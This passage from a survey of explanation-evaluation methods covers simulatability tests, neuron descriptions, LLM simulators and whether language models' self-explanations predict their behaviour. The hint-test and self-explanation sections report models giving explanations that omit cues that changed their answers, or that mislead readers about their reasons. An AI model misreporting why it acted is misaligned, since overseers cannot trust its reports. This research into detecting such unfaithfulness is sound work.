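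Causal accuracy is therefore a well-defined target only once researchers specify the inputs, the permitted mappings, what replaces an activation, and how they measure the output. Anyone with access to the model can then repeat the test, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's patience, memory or expectations, which is an advantage over experiments on people. As with tests on outputs, a failed prediction shows that something in the explanation is wrong, but a perfect score is weaker evidence because an incompatible explanation may also score perfectly.

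Researchers have to supply the conditions for these tests themselves. A regulator could tell the two banks apart by altering one figure in the census table, because it is clear what the table is and what each figure means. In a trained network, researchers first have to find the equivalent of the table and decide what would count as altering a figure.

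## Language models in place of human observers (2020–2026)

Swaps and ablations can test an explanation that identifies parts inside a model. But many explanations are sentences, highlighted words or lists of concepts, and an observer has to turn these into predictions before anyone can score them. In the early experiments the observers were people, which made the tests slow, expensive and imprecise. Hase and Bansal's students, for instance, had at most 32 examples to learn from. From 2020, researchers began to replace people with trained models, which can learn from thousands. In *ConSim* (2025), Poché, Jacovi and colleagues used a commercial language model as the observer and ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7.

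This replacement changes what the test measures. In the loan example, the complete list of weights gives a person no simulatability gain, but a program could copy the weights and predict every decision, so the list would get the highest possible score. To address this problem, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, allowed only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and included observers built differently from the model, which can't simply copy its weights. The researchers then consider human readers only when they choose the format. A high score shows that a program learned something useful from a readable explanation, but not whether a person could.

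### Correcting for leakage

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the prediction test to explanations that models write in sentences. Researchers had mostly scored such explanations by how closely their wording matched human-written ones. Like agreement with human highlights, this measures plausibility.

Explanations written as sentences often reveal the answer. One question in the experiment asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. A model's explanation was that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who reads this can pick "exhaustion" from the list of choices without seeing the question. Hase and colleagues didn't consider this leakage a fault, since good explanations usually mention the answer. By their estimate, people's explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on common-sense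 questions and about 97% of the time on SNLI, the task of deciding how two sentences are logically related. But they wanted to know whether an explanation contributes anything beyond the answer.

Their observer was T5-Base, a small language model that they trained to predict the outputs of the model under study. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that the simulator learned to work from each alone. It then made three predictions for every test item: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the third prediction was right, they counted the explanation as leaking. They calculated the simulatability gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items and took the plain average of the two:

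leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

In an invented test with 100 items, the calculation might look like this.

| Items | Number | Right from the input alone | Right with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 76 | 20 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 72 | 86 | 14 points |

The ordinary gain is 14 points, but the adjusted score is only 5, because the explanations that didn't give the answer away were misleading.

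The correction greatly changed some of the real results. With one model's explanations, the simulator was right on 93.72% of SNLI items, yet the adjusted score was −15.83 points. The best model, which writes an explanation for each possible answer and then chooses an answer, scored 6.74 on SNLI and 10.32 on the common-sense questions. People's explanations of their own answers scored 4.31 and 14.73 on the same two tasks.

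A good adjusted score is still weak evidence of faithfulness. Another of the models chooses its answer before writing an explanation, so the explanation need not reflect how it reached the answer. But it scored 4.34 on SNLI, about the same as people.

Pruthi and colleagues doubted that the averaging removes the effect of leakage at all. An explanation that only states the answer still receives its full gain within the leaking group. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined because the non-leaking group is empty. If all but one leak, half the score depends on a single item.

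### Explanations as training material

Pruthi and colleagues avoided the problem by withholding explanations during the test. They compared their set-up to one in which an applicant studies a university's past admissions decisions, some with the committee's reasons attached, and then predicts decisions on new applications. If the reasons help, the applicant should predict better than someone who saw only the decisions.

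In their main experiment, the "teacher" was a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. An explanation method marked the 10% of words in each review that it ranked as most important to the teacher's output. A "student" model then learned to imitate the teacher from the reviews, the teacher's outputs and the marked words. The researchers either pushed the student's attention towards the marked words or trained it to predict both the teacher's output and which words were marked. They then tested the student on new reviews without marks and compared it with a student trained without them.

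The table shows results for a BERT student trained by the first method on 1,000 reviews. The last column gives the same explanations' scores on comprehensiveness, the erasure test.

| Source of the marked words | Student's accuracy at predicting the teacher | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 91.5% | – |
| Attention | 93.9% | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 0.17 |
| LIME | 91.3% | 0.32 |
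| Random words | 90.6% | 0.04 |
| Marks that reveal the answer | 82.8% | 0.04 |

The last row checks for leakage. The researchers marked the first 10% of the words in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. An observer who had these marks during the test could infer every answer from them, but a student that had them only during training did worse than one given no marks.

LIME came first on comprehensiveness but gave this student no benefit. Pruthi and colleagues attribute its high erasure score to the fact that LIME fits its explanation to texts with words missing, which resemble the texts in an erasure test. Across all students and tasks, the rankings from the two kinds of test agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.39 (where 1 means identical order). So replacing people with programs does not make the prediction test a test of faithfulness, or at least not of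 the same kind of faithfulness that erasure tests measure.

The results also depend on the student. Rankings from different students and training methods had an average correlation of 0.52. Explanations helped most when the student had few examples. On a question-answering task, they raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples, by 2.9 points with 4,000 and not at all with 16,000. The same explanation can therefore help an observer who has seen few of the model's outputs but not one who has seen many.

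Some later researchers went back to supplying explanations during the test. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, considered this safe for highlighted words because highlighting adds nothing to the input. But Pruthi and colleagues' marks also used only words from the input, and the position of those words revealed the answer.

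### Descriptions of single neurons

Researchers have tested the same short descriptions of what a neuron responds to by both prediction and intervention, which makes these descriptions useful for comparing the two standards. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write and score a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*).

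As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise it in *Automated Interpretability*, the first step is to show a language model some text with the neuron's activations and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then receives only this description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of ten passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect description would score 1. This is forward simulation in which GPT-4 predicts a neuron's activation instead of a model's output.

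OpenAI's announcement of the work reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. It also noted that even a description with a perfect score would cover only the text that activates a neuron, not how the neuron then affects the model's output. A neuron that responds to full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions might fail on unfamiliar text, because they only state a correlation.

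In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They first tested these descriptions on text again, this time choosing the text differently. For each description, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description.

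The neurons responded to only 64% of the phrases that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the text that activated them matched those descriptions. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

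Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy using the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". A test would reveal the error only if one of its passages contained "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, a test with five random passages will include at least one about 0.5% of the time, and the description can get a perfect score in the other 99.5% of tests. Similarly, the income rule in the loan example scored 90 because few of the applicants could expose its error.

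In their second test, Huang and colleagues intervened on the neurons' activations. They used tasks that depended on the described concept and that GPT-2 XL always got right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation with the one it has on a different year, or on a word that isn't a year, should change the answer accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied, and concluded that even the most confident descriptions had "little to no causal efficacy".

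Some of the descriptions may still be accurate about when a neuron is active. A neuron may reliably respond to years, but if many others do the same, changing one of them may have no visible effect. Huang and colleagues' own data suggest this kind of overlap. When they trained a probe to detect a concept from 16 neurons with similar descriptions, it did only slightly better than a probe on 16 random neurons from one layer (0.73 against 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect). A description that helps people predict when a neuron is active may therefore not help them change the model by editing that neuron.

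They also found that plain English is a poor format for precise claims. Before they could test "years between 2000 and 2003", they had to decide whether it included 2000 and 2003. When a language model does the scoring, the score depends partly on how the model interprets such ambiguities.

### Language models that read the explanation

By 2023 a language model could take in an explanation as part of its instructions, without special training. *ALMANACS* (2023), by Mills and colleagues, used this approach to compare a wide range of explanations. It left out concept-based explanations, according to Poché and colleagues, who tried to fill that gap with ConSim.

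A concept-based explanation summarizes a model's activations using a limited number of concepts and gives each concept's weight for each possible output. A model that guesses people's jobs from their biographies might have a concept that is active for text about teeth and counts strongly towards "dentist". Poché and colleagues wanted to know which of the many methods for extracting concepts from activations produce concepts that help an observer.

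In their test, the simulator first reads a description of the task and, in some versions, the main concepts for each class. In most versions it then studies examples with the model's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each. Finally, it predicts the model's outputs on new texts without seeing explanations for them. Because scores on different datasets aren't comparable, the researchers ranked the methods in each experimental setting, treated each ranking as a vote, and counted how often each method beat each of the others.

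With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first. This method treats each text as a sum of concepts and allows no negative amounts. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second place, and two older statistical methods ranked below giving no explanation at all. The same method came first with two versions of Google's Gemini as simulators, and the rest of the order was similar. Concepts labelled with the five words that activate them most did better than concepts labelled by a more advanced language model.

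Methods ranked higher if their concepts were more faithful, meaning that they preserved more of the information in the model's activations, and if their explanations were simpler. Poché and colleagues concluded that the test measures some trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity, but could not determine how much each one counts.

Explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions when it could see the real names of the classes, such as "surgeon". The researchers suspected that it was ignoring the concepts and just doing the task itself, so they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". Explanations then clearly helped.

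### Two shortcuts

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026 with the same lead author as ConSim, repeated the experiment with different simulators and added heat-map-style word scores and written justifications. It broadly reproduced ConSim's ranking of methods. It also found that simulators can get good scores in two ways unrelated to understanding the model.

The simplest shortcut for a simulator is to do the task itself and give its own answer as the prediction. The test texts were balanced so that the model had classified half of them correctly and half incorrectly, a control that Hase and Bansal had used with people. A simulator that always gives the true label will therefore score 0.5. But on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only a task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the model's outputs. Out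 of 100 texts, a score of 0.7 requires matching the model on at least 20 of the 50 that it got wrong. Since the simulators had no examples of the model's mistakes, they were probably making many of the same mistakes independently, perhaps because the same texts are confusing for both.

Similarly, a language model that knows how banks usually lend might guess that high earners get loans, and so match 90 of the loan model's 100 decisions before reading any explanation. Learning the true postcode rule could then raise its score by at most ten points, compared with 40 for the observer in the original example, and a noisy test might miss so small an improvement.

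In the replication, concepts and word scores raised the main simulator's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings. Very different explanations could lead to the same score. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for dentists included "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another's included "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Both gave an average score of 0.712. Telling the simulator to imitate the model generally lowered scores.

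The paper presents the shortcut as a hypothesis. Small gains could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information, and the experiments don't establish that the simulators ignored them. However, the gains were clearest on a dataset with easily confused classes, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator did less well by solving the task directly, as one would expect if simulators rely on explanations only when they can't solve the task without them.

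Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but allows another. To show this, the researchers created an intentionally empty explanation that uses the class names as its concepts. The explanation is useless when the simulator can already see that the model's output is "surgeon", but when the output is "Class_0", the simulator can learn from it what the label stands for and go back to doing the task itself. When the class names were hidden, this empty explanation beat every other concept method.

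This casts doubt on the clear gains that ConSim found after hiding the class names. Part of the benefit may have come from concepts such as "teeth", which let the simulator work out that a certain label means "dentist". Removing the class names from the explanations as well wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms and related words would still reveal them. Withholding explanations of the test items, as Hase and Bansal did to prevent leakage, doesn't help either, because the simulator learns what the labels mean from the earlier examples and can apply this to any new text.

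The paper recommends including the empty explanation in every test with hidden names, so that readers can see whether a method does better than simply naming the class. It also advises researchers to:

- include even more of the model's mistakes, where its behaviour differs most from correct answers
- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from general knowledge
- use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each
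- repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of the effects as well as their significance.

None of the simulators in the replication had more than 15 billion parameters, and none reasoned step by step before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations. But they would also be better at solving the task directly, so the first shortcut won't necessarily disappear as models improve.

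### Whether simulators agree with people

Researchers who use LLM simulators usually justify them as substitutes for people. Poché and colleagues cite a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues in which language models' results correlated strongly with human performance, but they admit there is no proof that people would rank the methods in ConSim as language models do. Sun and colleagues go further and call the link between automatic simulatability and usefulness to people "established". They cite Pruthi and colleagues' work as evidence that a trained model can stand in for human understanding.

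Pruthi and colleagues also ran an experiment with people, but it neither confirms nor refutes the ranking from the student models. They showed 30 crowdworkers 40 film reviews with the teacher's outputs and marked words, then asked them to predict the teacher's output on 20 more. People who had seen words marked at random were right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for words marked by attention and 68% for LIME. With only about ten people in each group, none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers suggested letting people try their own inputs, but when Arora and colleagues did so, explanations still didn't improve people's guesses.

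*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) treats the gap between Pruthi and colleagues' two sets of results as confirmation that their procedure did not model a human study. A student model that adjusts its weights over thousands of reviews does something quite different from a person who reads 40. The paper proposes giving the program the same information a person would see in the study it replaces. This makes the comparison fairer, but the program may still use that information differently from a person.

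The most direct comparison comes from Hase and colleagues, three of whom took T5's place as the simulator for 600 items. They agreed with T5 more about which explanations leaked (rank correlation 0.53) than about which ones helped (0.29). Explanations turned a wrong prediction into a right one for T5 on 159 items. The same explanations corrected the human simulators' predictions on 50 of those items, made no difference on 104 and misled them on five. People could often predict the output from the input alone when T5 couldn't, so they had less to gain. The human simulators were experts who knew the purpose of the test, and ordinary users might have agreed with T5 even less.

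Hase and colleagues also found that people and models were each better at predicting answers from their own kind, by an average of about 13 points. An LLM simulator could therefore be misleading, because its similarity to the language model it predicts may let it do well without information that a person would find essential.

Automatic observers don't always agree either. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares a language model that reads explanations with a student model that trains on them. For explanations made by inserting word scores into a fixed sentence template, the two observers' improvements were only weakly related and sometimes moved in opposite directions. At least one observer must therefore be a poor measure of how much such explanations help people. When simulators do agree, it may be because they share a shortcut. Three of the four simulators in the ConSim replication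 made the same prediction about 85% of the time, but they would also do this if all three classified the texts themselves and made little use of the explanations.

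## Whether models' own explanations predict their behaviour (2023–2026)

In 2020, Hase and colleagues had to train models to write explanations. Later language models explain their answers in fluent prose when a user asks. Users don't need access to the model's internals to get these self-explanations, and they can ask follow-up questions about them. But Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that language models learn to imitate people explaining human decisions. A self-explanation may therefore give the reasons a person would have had for the answer, even if something else produced it in the model.

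Some self-explanations, which researchers call post-hoc, come after the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out a series of steps before answering, so the steps can influence the answer. But the model may also write steps that lead to an answer it would have given anyway.

### Hint tests

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its own answer by adding a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the cue changed the answer, a faithful explanation has to mention it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, credit Turpin and colleagues with drawing wide attention to unfaithful explanations in 2023 by showing that models interpret evidence selectively in their reasoning to reach a conclusion that seems predetermined.

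Models' explanations still often leave out the cue that influenced their answers. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen models why they had given answers that a cue had made much more likely. When the cue was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, the smaller model attributed 1% of these answers to it and the larger model none. When the cue accompanied an exam question, the smaller model attributed 9% to it and the larger model 38%.

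Hint tests are useful because researchers know one real cause of the answer. But they cover only the causes researchers thought to plant, and they work only if the model follows the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that better models will stop following such cues, which will leave hint tests with nothing to measure. Not every model has stopped yet. Six of Hase and Potts's cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on an average of 35% of exam questions, and six others on 16%.

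### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues used counterfactual simulation to test self-explanations without planting a cause for the model's answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also answers "yes" for penguins. If it does, the explanation has led the reader to a correct prediction, even though not all birds can fly.

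In their procedure, a language model writes several related questions for each explanation. A reader then judges whether the explanation implies an answer to each one. Readers may use common sense to fill gaps, but must follow the explanation wherever it applies. The researchers discard questions for which the explanation implies nothing, and calculate two scores from the rest:

precision = questions on which the model gives the implied answer ÷ questions with an implied answer

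generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions with an implied answer

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. An explanation scores higher on generality if it applies to more varied questions, so "Humans do not eat meat" would score higher than "Muslims do not eat pork".

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on questions with two possible answers, which Chen and colleagues considered low. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and gave relevant facts, but a reader who relied on it would have expected GPT-4 to answer "yes" to the second question.

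Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make the explanations more precise. To test the method, the researchers made each model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score can at least distinguish ordinary explanations from very bad ones. But without a comparison group that saw no explanations, a precision of 80% doesn't measure how much the explanations helped.

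### Eighteen models on structured questions

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline and tested more recent models. They turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers. Six of the datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employee turnover, personal income and the outcome of a bank's marketing calls, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. A typical question describes a patient by age, sex, type of chest pain and half a dozen other facts, and asks whether the patient has heart disease.

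For each question, the researchers picked a counterfactual from the same datasets, a real case that differed in at most two features. They used real cases because automatic edits can produce nonsense, such as medically inconsistent patients. Keeping the cases similar also avoids testing knowledge irrelevant to the explanation. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't help someone predict the model's answer unless they know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

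There were 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in total. Each of 18 models answered the questions and explained its answers. Five language models served as simulators. Given the original question and the model's answer to it, they predicted the model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

The same gain means more when there is less room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues divided it by the largest gain possible:

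normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the normalized gain is 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or 27%, meaning that the explanations removed 27% of the simulator's errors. Rises from 0.90 to 0.92 and from 0.50 to 0.60 would each give 20%. When the baseline is very high, the score is unreliable because a few predictions can change it greatly.

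Explanations from all 18 models helped. The table shows five of them, with results averaged over the simulators.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
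| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

The first two rows show the lowest and highest of the 18 results. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no such trend. A small open model had the best score.

The normalized gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse (the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%). Part of the remaining error comes from randomness in the models' answers. Qwen3-32B doesn't always give the same answer, so even a simulator that always knew its most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of only 77.8%. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has another cause.

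Mayne and colleagues also counted explanations that led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. These made up about 15% of the explanations from the smallest Qwen model and 5–10% of those from most of the larger ones. In one traffic dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. Nothing in the explanation suggested that sex mattered, so a reader would have expected the car to continue straight both times.

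Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 produced a similar one on the same dilemma. Mayne and colleagues think the models gave misleading explanations mostly because they had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task. Hidden social bias did not account for most of the misleading explanations. In the income task, such explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age.

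### Explanations from other models

Any sensible text about the question could improve predictions. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family and only simulators unrelated to either model.

| Family of the model that answered | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
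|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves. Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning most of these models write before answering, but Gemma 3 models, which don't do this, still had a small advantage.

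However, the other models' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence that a model can report on its own workings, because a model without access to those workings can produce it too. The self-explanations could still be correct. If two models both predict heart disease from chest pain and age, either one can correctly state the other's criteria.

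*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found something similar for chain-of-thought reasoning. Three small open models answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, in percentage points. The attribution methods identify the parts of the passage that most affected the answer and describe them in words.

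| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Post-hoc self-explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

When the simulator received Llama's reasoning but had to predict the other two models' behaviour, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. The paper concludes that the reasoning helped mainly because it contained useful information about the task. In one example, the reasoning noted that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question was when that office was founded. Without knowing how the model reads a passage, the simulator could infer that it would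 decline to answer. Testing on a second question doesn't prevent this form of leakage when both questions concern the same text.

Reasoning before the answer doesn't always have this advantage. Chen and colleagues found that it was not substantially more precise than post-hoc explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an earlier study by the team behind the comparison above, found that post-hoc explanations did slightly better. That study used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, so there was no shared passage for the reasoning to summarise.

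### People reading self-explanations

The earlier study also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. They first made predictions after seeing the original question and GPT-4's answer to it, then predicted again with GPT-4's explanation as well. The study used 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each. Language models wrote some of the follow-ups, and others came from fixed kinds of edit, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

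People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. The accuracy gain and the sample are both small, and seeing each item a second time could have produced some of the gain, though the paper describes the explanations as helpful to people. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and it is a risk if people act on their predictions.

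Participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the follow-up question. For instance, the explanation that only eligible pupils get free school lunches implies an answer to a follow-up about whether few pupils are guaranteed one. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, people remained unsure. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One reasoned that, because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

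LLM simulators benefited far more from the explanations. A weaker one gained about 30 points and a stronger one about 15. On the items that people also judged, the simulator's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. These results give little reason to assume that the gains Mayne and colleagues measured with simulators would carry over to human readers.

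### Unexpected behaviour in open-ended conversations

Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviour that nobody had designed a test for. Their automated system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with a chatbot, and collects 30 responses to each. A second language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses and tries to find its cause by editing the prompt and rerunning the first model, typically testing five to 15 edits.

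For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently misled the model, since the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses when the system renamed them "a" and "b" without changing what the function does.

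Each test item, drawn from these experiments, pairs a conversation with a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A simulator reads both and judges whether the claim is true. A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are also plausible, because they come from edits that the investigating model selected to test.

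The researchers asked Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to explain their own behaviour, and gave the explanations to five simulators of varying ability. The explanations did not improve the simulators' predictions of either model's behaviour.

Tools that read a model's activations did no better. Neither sparse autoencoders nor two methods that describe activations in plain English improved on reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. In one tool's output, a language model found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The comparison excluded tools that change activations, because using them could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

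### Why the results conflict

The choice of model doesn't explain why self-explanations helped in one study and not in the other. Both tested Qwen3-8B, which had a normalized gain of 29.2% in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues switched off its step-by-step reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which have none, did well on the structured questions.

A more likely reason for the conflict is that the tasks differ in how many things could have caused the model's behaviour. The heart disease question lists nine facts, and the second case changes at most two of them, so an explanation that names the facts that mattered will often cover the change. In a conversation containing a 50-line script, almost anything could cause a mistake, and the model may not mention the cause. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the conflict.

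The researchers also selected behaviour because it was unexpected. Self-explanations tend to give sensible reasons, which help predict what a model will do when it behaves sensibly. This would explain why other models' explanations were almost as useful on the structured questions, and why self-explanations failed on strange behaviour, where the obvious reasons are usually wrong. One model had to choose two programmes from a list of 14, and picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its reasoning mentioned that the programme was a big hit. But the programme was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses.

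The simulators' ability also matters. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved the three weaker simulators' scores by 11 to 12 points and the two stronger ones' by about five. Normalizing reduces this difference but doesn't remove it, with gains of roughly 33% to 36% for the weaker simulators and 23% for the stronger. Stronger simulators can predict more without explanations, so explanations help them less. But simulator ability can't fully explain the conflicting results, because weak simulators gained nothing from untrained self-explanations in Karvonen and colleagues' test. Testing the same simulators on both kinds of question would show how much of the conflict is due to the task.

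### From faithfulness to prediction, and back

Mayne and colleagues base their measure on the principle that anyone who reads a faithful explanation should become better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This is reasonable only if four conditions hold. The observer must be able to use the explanation, which rules out the list of the loan model's weights, and must not already know its content. The explanation must bear on whatever changes between the two inputs, and the model must behave consistently enough to be predictable. If any condition fails, a faithful explanation may not improve the observer's predictions, so a low score is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Karvonen and colleagues' null result may partly reflect explanations that were true but didn't address the particular edit.

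The reverse inference, from better prediction to faithfulness, is even weaker. In the loan example, the false income rule raised the observer's accuracy from 60% to 90%, a normalized gain of 75%. That is more than twice 36.5%, the highest overall score of any model in the study by Mayne and colleagues, who describe a score of 100% as "perfectly faithful". Even a perfect score would not establish how the model computes its outputs, as the two banks with identical decisions show.

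Using real cases as counterfactuals makes this problem harder to detect. Real cases avoid the strange inputs that caused problems for erasure tests, but they keep the correlations in the data. Few pairs of real loan applicants would differ in only one of income and postcode, so few would expose the income rule.

Explanations can also improve predictions by correcting a simulator's bias. Without explanations, all five simulators predicted too often that the model would change its answer. Qwen3-32B, acting as a simulator, wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the pairs where the answer stayed the same, but in only 20.4% when given explanations. If the answer stayed the same in about 65% of all pairs, this reduction alone would account for the simulator's entire gain of 11.9 points. Mayne and colleagues see the correction as a benefit of the explanations. But a text that merely led the simulator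 to expect more consistency could have a similar effect, even if it contained nothing true about the model's reasons. Mayne and colleagues report that their overall conclusion holds with alternative baselines, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

The small advantage of self-explanations over other models' explanations is better evidence of self-knowledge, because it controls for general information about the task. But Mayne and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the information behind this advantage can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs, because the other models had only explained their own answers and had not studied the model whose behaviour was being predicted.

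Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect its own behaviour, and trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen. They then repeated the test with Llama as the subject. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The models made yes-or-no predictions instead of giving explanations, and the researchers allow that an advantage in self-prediction might appear with more training data. Earlier studies that they cite reached conflicting conclusions about whether models have privileged access to information about themselves.

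The studies also differ in what they claim to measure. Mayne and colleagues call their score a measure of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* claims that the explanations can be useful, but explicitly makes no claim that they are faithful. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and exclude claims about internal computation. Their definition fits the evidence best, because changing a prompt and observing the response can show that the names "max" and "min" caused an error, but not how the model used those names.

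### Training on the measure

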